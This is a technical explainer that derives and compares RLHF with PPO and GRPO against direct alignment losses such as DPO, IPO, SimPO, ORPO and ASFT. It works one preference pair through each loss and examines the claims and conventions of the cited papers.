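# Direct Alignment Algorithms and RLHF: Do the Reported Advantages Hold Up?

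## RLHF, and the steps that direct alignment removes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

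Direct alignment algorithms aim at the same result without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They train the language model directly on the marked pairs, with a single loss (the quantity that training minimizes). Most of them derive from Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO did as well as RLHF or better on the tasks they tried, and that it was much simpler to run. Simplicity mattered a good deal at the time. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most "aligned" open models had only imitated example responses. Dozens of DPO variants followed, many of them claimed to beat DPO or RLHF, but it is far from obvious how many of those claims hold up when the starting model, tuning, data or test changes.

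### One preference pair in three stages

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, hence the $\pi$.

Suppose the prompt is a long forum post followed by a request for a summary. A model fresh from pretraining on web text may continue the post instead. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), corrects this by training the model to imitate good responses written by people. Training minimises $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, which makes those responses more probable. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting SFT model can write summaries, but their quality is uneven. For our post, it writes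 one summary that gives the writer's problem and the question at the end, and another that repeats the opening line and omits the question.

A labeler marks the first as chosen ($y_w$, for "wins") and the second as rejected ($y_l$, for "loses"). Prompt, chosen response and rejected response together make a preference pair, and the second stage fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to many such pairs. The link between a numerical reward and a yes-or-no mark is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

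$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the good summary has reward 1.5 and the poor one 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the good one. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Training the reward model minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which is ordinary binary classification.

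In practice, the reward model is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer changed to output a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt and used every pair in each ranking as a comparison. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with about 70% accuracy. The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across labelers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which three people each rank three answers consistently, but two-to-one majorities prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No reward function can fit all three of these preferences. Standard RLHF and DPO share this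 problem.

The third stage no longer uses the pair. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes new summaries of its own, and the reward model scores them. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

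Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. If the policy has made a summary 148 times as probable as it was under the reference, the log-ratio is 5, and at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty takes 0.5 off the summary's reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward odd, poorly written responses that still score well, or collapse onto a few of them.

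Gradient descent cannot be applied directly to this objective, since the policy produces discrete tokens by sampling. The usual tool is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models it runs as a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value function, predicts from each partial response how much reward to expect. The gap between what came and what the value function predicted is the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each token, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, so it needs a brake. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its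 probability when sampled, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good token brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. On seven robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximate limit on how far one update can move the policy, without the heavier second-order computation of PPO's predecessor. The clip restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, while the KL penalty restrains the whole run relative to the SFT model.

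Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a later alternative that drops the value function. The policy samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO still needs a reward, which can come from a learned reward model or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer, as in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

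### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues runs as follows.

Hold the reward function fixed and look at one prompt. Writing out the KL term, dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

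This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, the *partition function* $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

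The optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The optimum then gives the better response a probability of 73% at $\beta=1$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.1$.

The formula is exact but useless for computing anything directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is the size Llama 3 uses, there are more than $10^{255}$ possible texts of fifty tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

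$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. Both summaries of our forum post carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of policies. Put the network under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed marks most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

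$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities standing in for the reward.

Run the pair of summaries through it. At the start the policy equals the reference, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Some steps later the log-ratio of the good summary might be +2 and that of the poor one −3. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. The gradient of the loss for this pair is

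$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

so a descent step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the ordering comes right (0.5 at the start, 0.38 now). The weight does real work. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a baseline that raised one probability and lowered the other without it, the model answered summarisation prompts with the word "when" over and over. The weight does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable, though. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, and Lambert points to a run on a one-billion-parameter model in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

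Two steps in the derivation assume that the policy can be any distribution. The first is the claim that $\pi^*$ is the optimum, which holds when the search runs over what Rafailov and colleagues call in their appendix a "general non-parametric policy class". A real network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions. If $\pi^*$ is not among them, the network's best attainable policy under the penalised objective is a different one, and its log-ratio need not equal the reward up to a constant. The second step, substituting $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$, is then unjustified. Rafailov and colleagues do prove that the rewriting loses no generality in the rewards it can express. If the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function matches the log-ratio of *some* policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. However, the proof does not show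 that a given network can represent that policy. The equivalence of DPO and RLHF therefore holds for ideal optima, and trained models can depart from it.

### What becomes simpler

"Simpler" covers several separate savings.

| | RLHF with PPO | RLHF with GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in use during the preference stage | Policy, reference, reward model, value function | Policy, reference, reward model or answer checker | Policy, reference |
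| Earlier training besides SFT | Reward model | Reward model, unless a checker replaces it | None |
| Responses sampled during training | New ones from the current policy in every round | A group per prompt in every round | None |
| Main settings | $\beta$, learning rate, batch size, clip range, passes per batch, value-function settings, reward-model training | $\beta$, learning rate, batch size, clip range, group size, reward-model training | $\beta$, learning rate, batch size, number of passes |

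PPO keeps four networks in memory, while DPO keeps two, the policy and the reference, because its loss needs the reference's probabilities for both responses. Zeng and colleagues overlook the reference when they write that DPO keeps only the policy in memory. Because the pairs and the reference are both fixed, a trainer can reduce the count to one by computing the reference's probabilities once, storing them and unloading the reference. PPO's four networks are not always the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

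Avoiding sampling is probably the more important saving for anyone writing the code. PPO has to generate text one token at a time inside the training loop, while DPO only computes the probability of existing text, with a loss that takes about four lines of code. DPO also removes the separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in RLHF the reward model shapes both the policy and the value function, so a poor one can damage every later step. DPO avoids this source of error, but mislabeled preference pairs still affect its policy.

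DPO has fewer hyperparameters than PPO, but they still need tuning. Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with virtually no tuning. By default they used $\beta=0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 64 pairs, and they raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summarisation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as less complex and more stable to train. But according to Lambert, people didn't find the data and settings that made DPO work until about autumn 2023. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method in every setting to get the best from each.

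Direct alignment usually keeps the SFT stage. DPO replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but it still needs SFT to provide a sensible starting point and a reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for a dialogue dataset, they made one by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen responses. A few later methods, including ORPO and ASFT, combine SFT and preference training in one loss, so they count as one-stage methods, while DPO counts as two-stage.

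### Offline and online data

Removing the sampling loop also changes what the model learns from. Offline data exist before training starts, while online data come from the model as it trains, so they change with it. Standard DPO is offline. It trains on the two existing summaries of our forum post and never samples a new one from the current model. PPO and GRPO are online, but only in their responses. The human labels behind them may be just as old as DPO's, because a reward model scores the new text. Ouyang and colleagues could also have labelers compare output from newer policies, but most of their comparisons came from the SFT models.

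Offline pairs vary in how closely they resemble the output of the model being trained. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs came from a different SFT model trained in a similar way; in the dialogue experiment, they came from an unidentified large model. If the pairs cover little of what the policy tends to write, DPO gets little information about those responses, whereas a reward model can still score them, though perhaps wrongly. Online sampling can also make use of prompts without human labels. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT drew on about 31,000 such prompts, which plain DPO cannot use. DPO can also be trained online, by sampling new pairs from the current policy and having a person or a model label them. Comparing DPO with PPO is therefore separate from comparing offline with online training, though experiments often make both comparisons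 at once.

### The tests, and the terms of a comparison

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from six tests.

- AlpacaEval 2: an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo; the length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for the judge's taste for long answers.
- Arena-Hard: an AI judge compares answers to 500 difficult user queries with those of a fixed baseline model.
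- MT-Bench: an AI judge grades answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10.
- TL;DR summarisation: the model summarises Reddit posts, and a person or an AI judge compares the result with a reference summary.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic, each with one correct number.
- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions, each with a final answer to check.

Four of the six normally depend on a judge's preference, and small choices about the judge, such as the wording of its prompt, can decide a close comparison. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from the same DPO and PPO models using two prompts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. Human raters preferred them 58% of the time.

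Training involves more such choices. Two methods may start from different SFT models, train on different pairs, or be tuned with unequal searches over $\beta$ and the learning rate, and any of these can produce a gap in scores that is unrelated to the loss. Some differences cannot simply be removed, because they are part of the method. PPO, for example, trains on fresh samples, which require extra computation and bring in extra prompts. A comparison can equalise the human labels, the prompts or the computing budget, but rarely all three. What must two training runs share before a higher score for one shows that its method is better?

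## The direct alignment objectives and how they differ

Those two runs should differ only in the loss, so a fair comparison starts with knowing how the losses vary. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists twenty, including DPO, and sixteen of them keep a reference policy. The better-known ones differ mainly in four choices: how the loss scores a response, whether it compares the two responses' scores or treats each separately, whether it includes SFT, and whether it corrects for length or sets a target gap between the scores.

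### The four choices

Three scores are in common use. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, they rest on these quantities:

$$u(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \bar p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},\qquad o(y)=\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}.$$

The log-ratio $u$ comes from the DPO derivation and is the only one of the three scores that needs a reference policy. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) uses the mean log-probability per token, $\log\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) use the log-odds $o$.

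A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores. A pointwise loss has one term that pushes the chosen score up and another that pushes the rejected score down. Adding 1 to both scores therefore changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. If every response to a prompt has a high score, training with a pointwise loss adjusts the part of the score that the responses share, which has no effect on a pairwise loss.

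Any score can be used either in a loss on the difference between two scores or in a loss with a separate term for each score. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one model with each kind of loss, using the AlphaPO score $\frac{\beta}{\alpha}(1-\bar p^{-\alpha})$, which approaches SimPO's $\beta\log\bar p$ as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

| Method | Score | Ranking | Training | Length-normalised | Margin or target |
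|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio | Pairwise | Two-stage | No | None |
| IPO | Log-ratio | Pairwise | Two-stage | No | Gap of $1/(2\beta)$ |
| SimPO | Mean log-probability | Pairwise | Two-stage | Yes | Margin $\gamma$ |
| ORPO | Log-odds | Pairwise | One-stage | Yes | None |
| ASFT | Log-odds | Pointwise | One-stage | Yes | None |
| APO-Zero | Log-ratio | Pointwise | Two-stage | No | None |
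| NCA | Log-ratio | Pointwise | Two-stage | No | Chosen score only |
| Cal-DPO | Log-ratio | Pointwise, plus a pairwise term | Two-stage | No | $\pm 1/(2\beta)$ |

Two entries need qualification. The "yes" for ASFT's length normalisation follows Gorbatovski and colleagues; *ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the plain response probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in its formulas, and the difference is large. "One-stage" describes the loss, but the model may have been fine-tuned earlier. For example, Wang and colleagues applied ASFT to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

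*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies methods another way, by preference model, by how they constrain the policy, and by whether the data are online or offline. This scheme covers PPO and GRPO, which the table above omits, but it doesn't distinguish between pairwise and pointwise losses, a distinction needed to tell ORPO from ASFT.

### Losses that compare the two scores

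DPO's loss, in this notation, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w-u_l)\big),$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It keeps falling as the gap grows, only more and more slowly. If labelers always prefer one response to the other, no finite gap is large enough to minimise it.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic curve with a square:

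$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(u_w-u_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, IPO's loss is zero and training on that pair stops. Beyond it, the gradient reverses and pulls the two log-ratios back together. Raheja and Pochhi group DPO, IPO and the older SLiC-HF as functions of the scaled gap $z=\beta(u_w-u_l)$. SLiC-HF's loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, reaches zero at $z=1$ and, unlike IPO's, stays there as the gap widens.

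However, they write IPO as $(z-1)^2$, which sets the target gap at $1/\beta$. That is twice the target in the formula above, which both Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues use. Anyone who copies $\beta$ from one convention into code written for the other will unknowingly double or halve the target.

Raheja and Pochhi also include SimPO, ORPO and several other methods in this family. That seems too broad, since their general formula contains the difference between two log-ratios to a reference model, and ORPO has no reference model. SimPO can be made to fit, because Gorbatovski and colleagues note that it behaves as if its reference were uniform. A uniform reference gives every token the same probability, so after length normalisation it adds the same constant to both scores, and the constant cancels in the difference.

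With $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ for the values of $\bar p$ on the chosen and rejected responses, SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\bar p_w-\log\bar p_l)-\gamma\big).$$

The margin $\gamma$ shifts the logistic curve, so a pair that is only just in the right order still gets a strong push. The push falls to half its maximum when the gap in mean log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses reaches $\gamma/\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues held this ratio at 0.5 for their Llama 8B runs, as the SimPO paper recommends. Li lists a general $\beta$ of 0.1 and a SimPO margin of 0.5. If that $\beta$ also applied to SimPO, the ratio was 5 and the two studies used very different losses under the same name. With a ratio of 5, the push would not fall to half until the average chosen token was about 148 times as probable as the average rejected token.

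Because SimPO has no reference model, its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. Its $\beta$ only sets how steeply the loss responds to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. For reasons like this, the useful range of $\beta$ differs by orders of magnitude between methods. In their Llama experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, from 0.05 to 5 for SimPO and from 0.00005 to 0.003 for Cal-DPO. Comparing methods at the same $\beta$ is therefore unfair.

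ORPO grew out of an observation about SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model, OPT-350M, on the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset and tracked the rejected responses at the same time. Both became more probable. SFT rewards the right words and has no term that penalises the wrong ones, so ORPO adds such a term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p_w-\lambda\,\log\sigma(o_w-o_l).$$

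The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second is the preference term, weighted by $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues kept $\lambda$ small, from 0.1 for Mistral 7B to 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2.

The ORPO paper explains the odds as how many times likelier the model is to produce a response than not to produce it. This is wrong when the odds are computed from the length-normalised $\bar p$. A 20-token response with a log-probability of −40 has $\bar p=0.135$, which would mean the model produces it about one time in seven, but the probability of that exact text is about $4\times10^{-18}$. The odds therefore describe a typical token rather than the whole response. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that a length-normalised quantity like $\bar p$ is no longer strictly a probability.

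Using odds instead of probabilities matters more when the model is confident. When $\bar p$ is small, $1-\bar p$ is close to one, so the log-odds are nearly the same as the mean log-probability, and ORPO's preference term is close to SimPO with $\beta=1$ and no margin. The two differ when tokens are nearly certain. At $\bar p=0.99$, the mean log-probability is −0.01 and can barely rise further, while the log-odds are 4.6 and have no upper limit.

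The gradient has the same property, because each response's contribution is multiplied by $1/(1-\bar p)$. This factor increases with the response's likelihood, from 1.05 at $\bar p=0.05$ to 10 at $\bar p=0.9$. Hong and colleagues incorrectly write that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low.

### Losses that treat each response separately

ASFT has the same ingredients as ORPO, but it never subtracts one score from the other:

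$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\bar p_w-\lambda\,\big[\log\sigma(o_w)+\log\sigma(-o_l)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues call the weight $\beta$ and set it to 0.1, but it corresponds to ORPO's $\lambda$ rather than DPO's $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues later added a $\beta$ like DPO's inside the sigmoids of both preference terms, so that $\sigma(o_w)$ becomes $\sigma(\beta o_w)$. This gave ORPO and ASFT a parameter comparable to the one in the other methods. Setting $\beta=1$ recovers the original terms.

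Wang and colleagues argue for ASFT by comparing gradients. They write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and differentiate a Bradley-Terry loss with respect to each. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $x_1/x_2$, so they conclude that such losses suppress rejected responses faster than they promote chosen ones. ASFT's derivatives are $-1/x_1$ and $1/(1-x_2)$, which approach equal size as $x_1$ nears 1 and $x_2$ nears 0.

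I̶t is doubtful that this shows what they want.

The loss affects a network's parameters through the gradients of log-probabilities, so the derivative with respect to each probability must first be multiplied by that probability. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the resulting coefficients for the chosen and rejected responses are equal in magnitude, as in DPO's gradient, so any imbalance in DPO must come from how the two gradients interact inside the network. For ASFT, the coefficients are 1 and $x_2/(1-x_2)$, which are far from balanced unless the rejected response is already likely.

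ASFT needs length normalisation to penalise rejected responses. Without it, the gradient of the penalty is scaled by roughly the probability of the whole rejected response, which is about $10^{-13}$ for a 10-token response with log-probability −30. On responses of realistic length, ASFT without normalisation is therefore effectively SFT on the chosen responses.

The other pointwise losses in the table keep DPO's log-ratio. In the versions that Gorbatovski and colleagues compare, they are

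$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}Zero}}=-\sigma(\beta u_w)+\sigma(\beta u_l),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\beta u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta u_l),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)+\Big(u_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(u_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

APO-Zero (a form of Anchored Preference Optimization) uses the sigmoid without a logarithm. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flat at both ends, so the push on a response weakens as its log-ratio moves away from zero, even in the wrong direction. If a rejected response has reached $\beta u_l=5$, APO-Zero pushes it down with less than 3% of its maximum strength, whereas DPO pushes hardest on the pairs the model misranks most.

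The Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) loss includes the chosen response's log-ratio $u_w$ in two terms with opposite signs. These terms balance at $\beta u_w=\log 2$, so the chosen response has a finite target (a log-ratio of about 6.9 at $\beta=0.1$), but the loss pushes the rejected response's log-ratio down without limit. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) gives both responses a target, $+1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected. Its first term is pairwise, but it belongs with the pointwise losses because its two squared terms change when both scores shift together.

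Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes the separation furthest, since it needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of its own, "good" or "bad", such as a user might give with a thumbs-up button. Raheja and Pochhi give its general shape as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\big[w(y)\,\ell_+(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\big[w(y)\,\ell_-(y)\big],$$

with $\mathcal{D}^+$ for the good responses, $\mathcal{D}^-$ for the bad ones and $w$ for a weight. The functions $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ differ in shape, after the finding in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. KTO can also train on ordinary preference pairs if one splits each into a good and a bad example, but this discards information. The better of two poor summaries then counts as good.

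### One pair through five losses

In this example, the chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference. The rejected response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −29 under the reference. The log-ratios are $u_w=2$ and $u_l=-1$. The mean log-probabilities per token under the policy are −2 and −3, so $\bar p_w=0.135$ and $\bar p_l=0.050$.

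The last two columns below give the coefficients with which a gradient step raises the log-probability of each chosen token and lowers that of each rejected token.

| Loss | Calculation | Value | Up, per chosen token | Down, per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | $-\log\sigma(0.1\times 3)$ | 0.554 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| IPO, $\beta=0.1$ | $(3-5)^2$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | $-\log\sigma(2\times 1-1)$ | 0.313 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
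| ORPO, preference term | $-\log\sigma(-1.855+2.949)$ | 0.289 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| ASFT, preference term | $-\log 0.135-\log 0.950$ | 2.051 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The values are on different scales, so IPO's 4 doesn't indicate a worse result than ORPO's 0.289. The absolute size of the coefficients also means little, since adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. Their relative sizes within each row are more informative.

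DPO and IPO each apply a gradient weight of the same size to every token of both responses. If the gap between the responses is 3 and IPO's target is 5, IPO widens the gap to 5 and no further, while DPO keeps widening it with a shrinking weight.

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so tokens in a shorter response get a stronger push. If the rejected response is half as long as the chosen one, SimPO pushes each rejected token down twice as hard as it pushes each chosen token up, though the total push on each response is the same size.

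ORPO's preference term follows nearly the same pattern, but in the full loss the SFT term far outweighs it. At $\lambda=0.1$, the upward coefficient on each chosen token is 0.051 and the downward coefficient on each rejected token is 0.003, a ratio of about twenty to one. For this pair, ORPO is mostly imitation with a light penalty, which is also how Hong and colleagues present it. ASFT is lopsided even without its SFT term. With that term, and the weight of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, the ratio is about a hundred to one.

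The pair also shows how length normalisation can reverse an ordering. The rejected response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one in total. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a long response is almost always less probable than a short one. Per token, the chosen response is more probable, at 0.135 against 0.050. If SimPO used total log-probabilities with the same settings, it would compute $2\times(-40+30)-1=-21$ and give a loss of 21, a large penalty for a pair already in the right order per token.

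DPO can do without length normalisation because the reference model also assigns low probabilities to long texts, so the ratio cancels most, but not all, of the effect of length. In this example, the policy has raised the average log-probability of the chosen tokens by 0.1 relative to the reference and lowered that of the rejected tokens by 0.1. The chosen response's log-ratio is still twice as large in magnitude, because the response is twice as long.

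### How ORPO and ASFT are related

The sigmoid undoes the log-odds, so $\log\sigma(o)=\log\bar p$ and $\log\sigma(-o)=\log(1-\bar p)$. ASFT's preference term therefore reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{pref}}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\bar p_w-\log(1-\bar p_l).$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, applied once to the chosen response with the label "yes" and once to the rejected response with the label "no". On the example pair, the two parts are 2 and 0.051. Wang and colleagues derive the same reduction in their appendix as a step toward the gradient.

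For ORPO, write the sigmoid of the difference in log-odds as a fraction:

$$\sigma(o_w-o_l)=\frac{\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)}{\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)+\bar p_l(1-\bar p_w)}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives the identity that Gorbatovski and colleagues prove:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{pref}}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{pref}}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}+\log\big[\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)+\bar p_l(1-\bar p_w)\big].$$

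The bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ occurs. It cannot exceed one, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's term never exceeds ASFT's. In the example, the bracket is $0.129+0.043=0.172$ and its logarithm is −1.762, so ORPO's term is $2.051-1.762=0.289$, as in the table.

Gorbatovski and colleagues state the result for probabilities that sum to at most one. The argument doesn't need that condition, which matters because two length-normalised probabilities can easily sum to more. It also doesn't depend on odds, so for any score, the pairwise logistic loss is at most the sum of the two pointwise losses.

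They draw two further conclusions, and both go too far. One is that a separate SFT term may be redundant in ORPO and ASFT, because their preference terms already contain the SFT loss $-\log\bar p_w$. This is plainly right for ASFT, but in ORPO the logarithm of the bracket cancels much of that loss. Suppose $\bar p_w=0.01$ and $\bar p_l=0.0001$. The chosen response is still very unlikely, and ASFT's preference term is 4.6. ORPO's is only 0.01 and does little to raise $\bar p_w$ further, because the chosen response is already much more likely than the rejected one. Whether ORPO needs a separate SFT term therefore has to be settled by experiment, and they went on to test it.

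The other conclusion, that minimising ASFT's loss "automatically minimizes" ORPO's, does not follow from the first being an upper bound on the second, because a loss can rise while its upper bound falls. If training raises the probabilities of both responses in the example pair, to $\bar p_w=0.5$ and $\bar p_l=0.4$, ASFT's preference term falls from 2.051 to 1.204, while ORPO's rises from 0.289 to 0.511. Hong and colleagues saw this kind of joint rise in probabilities under SFT.

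The two agree at ASFT's minimum when labels are perfectly consistent, because both terms go to zero as $\bar p_w$ goes to one and $\bar p_l$ goes to zero. But labels are rarely that consistent. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, disagreed with one another.

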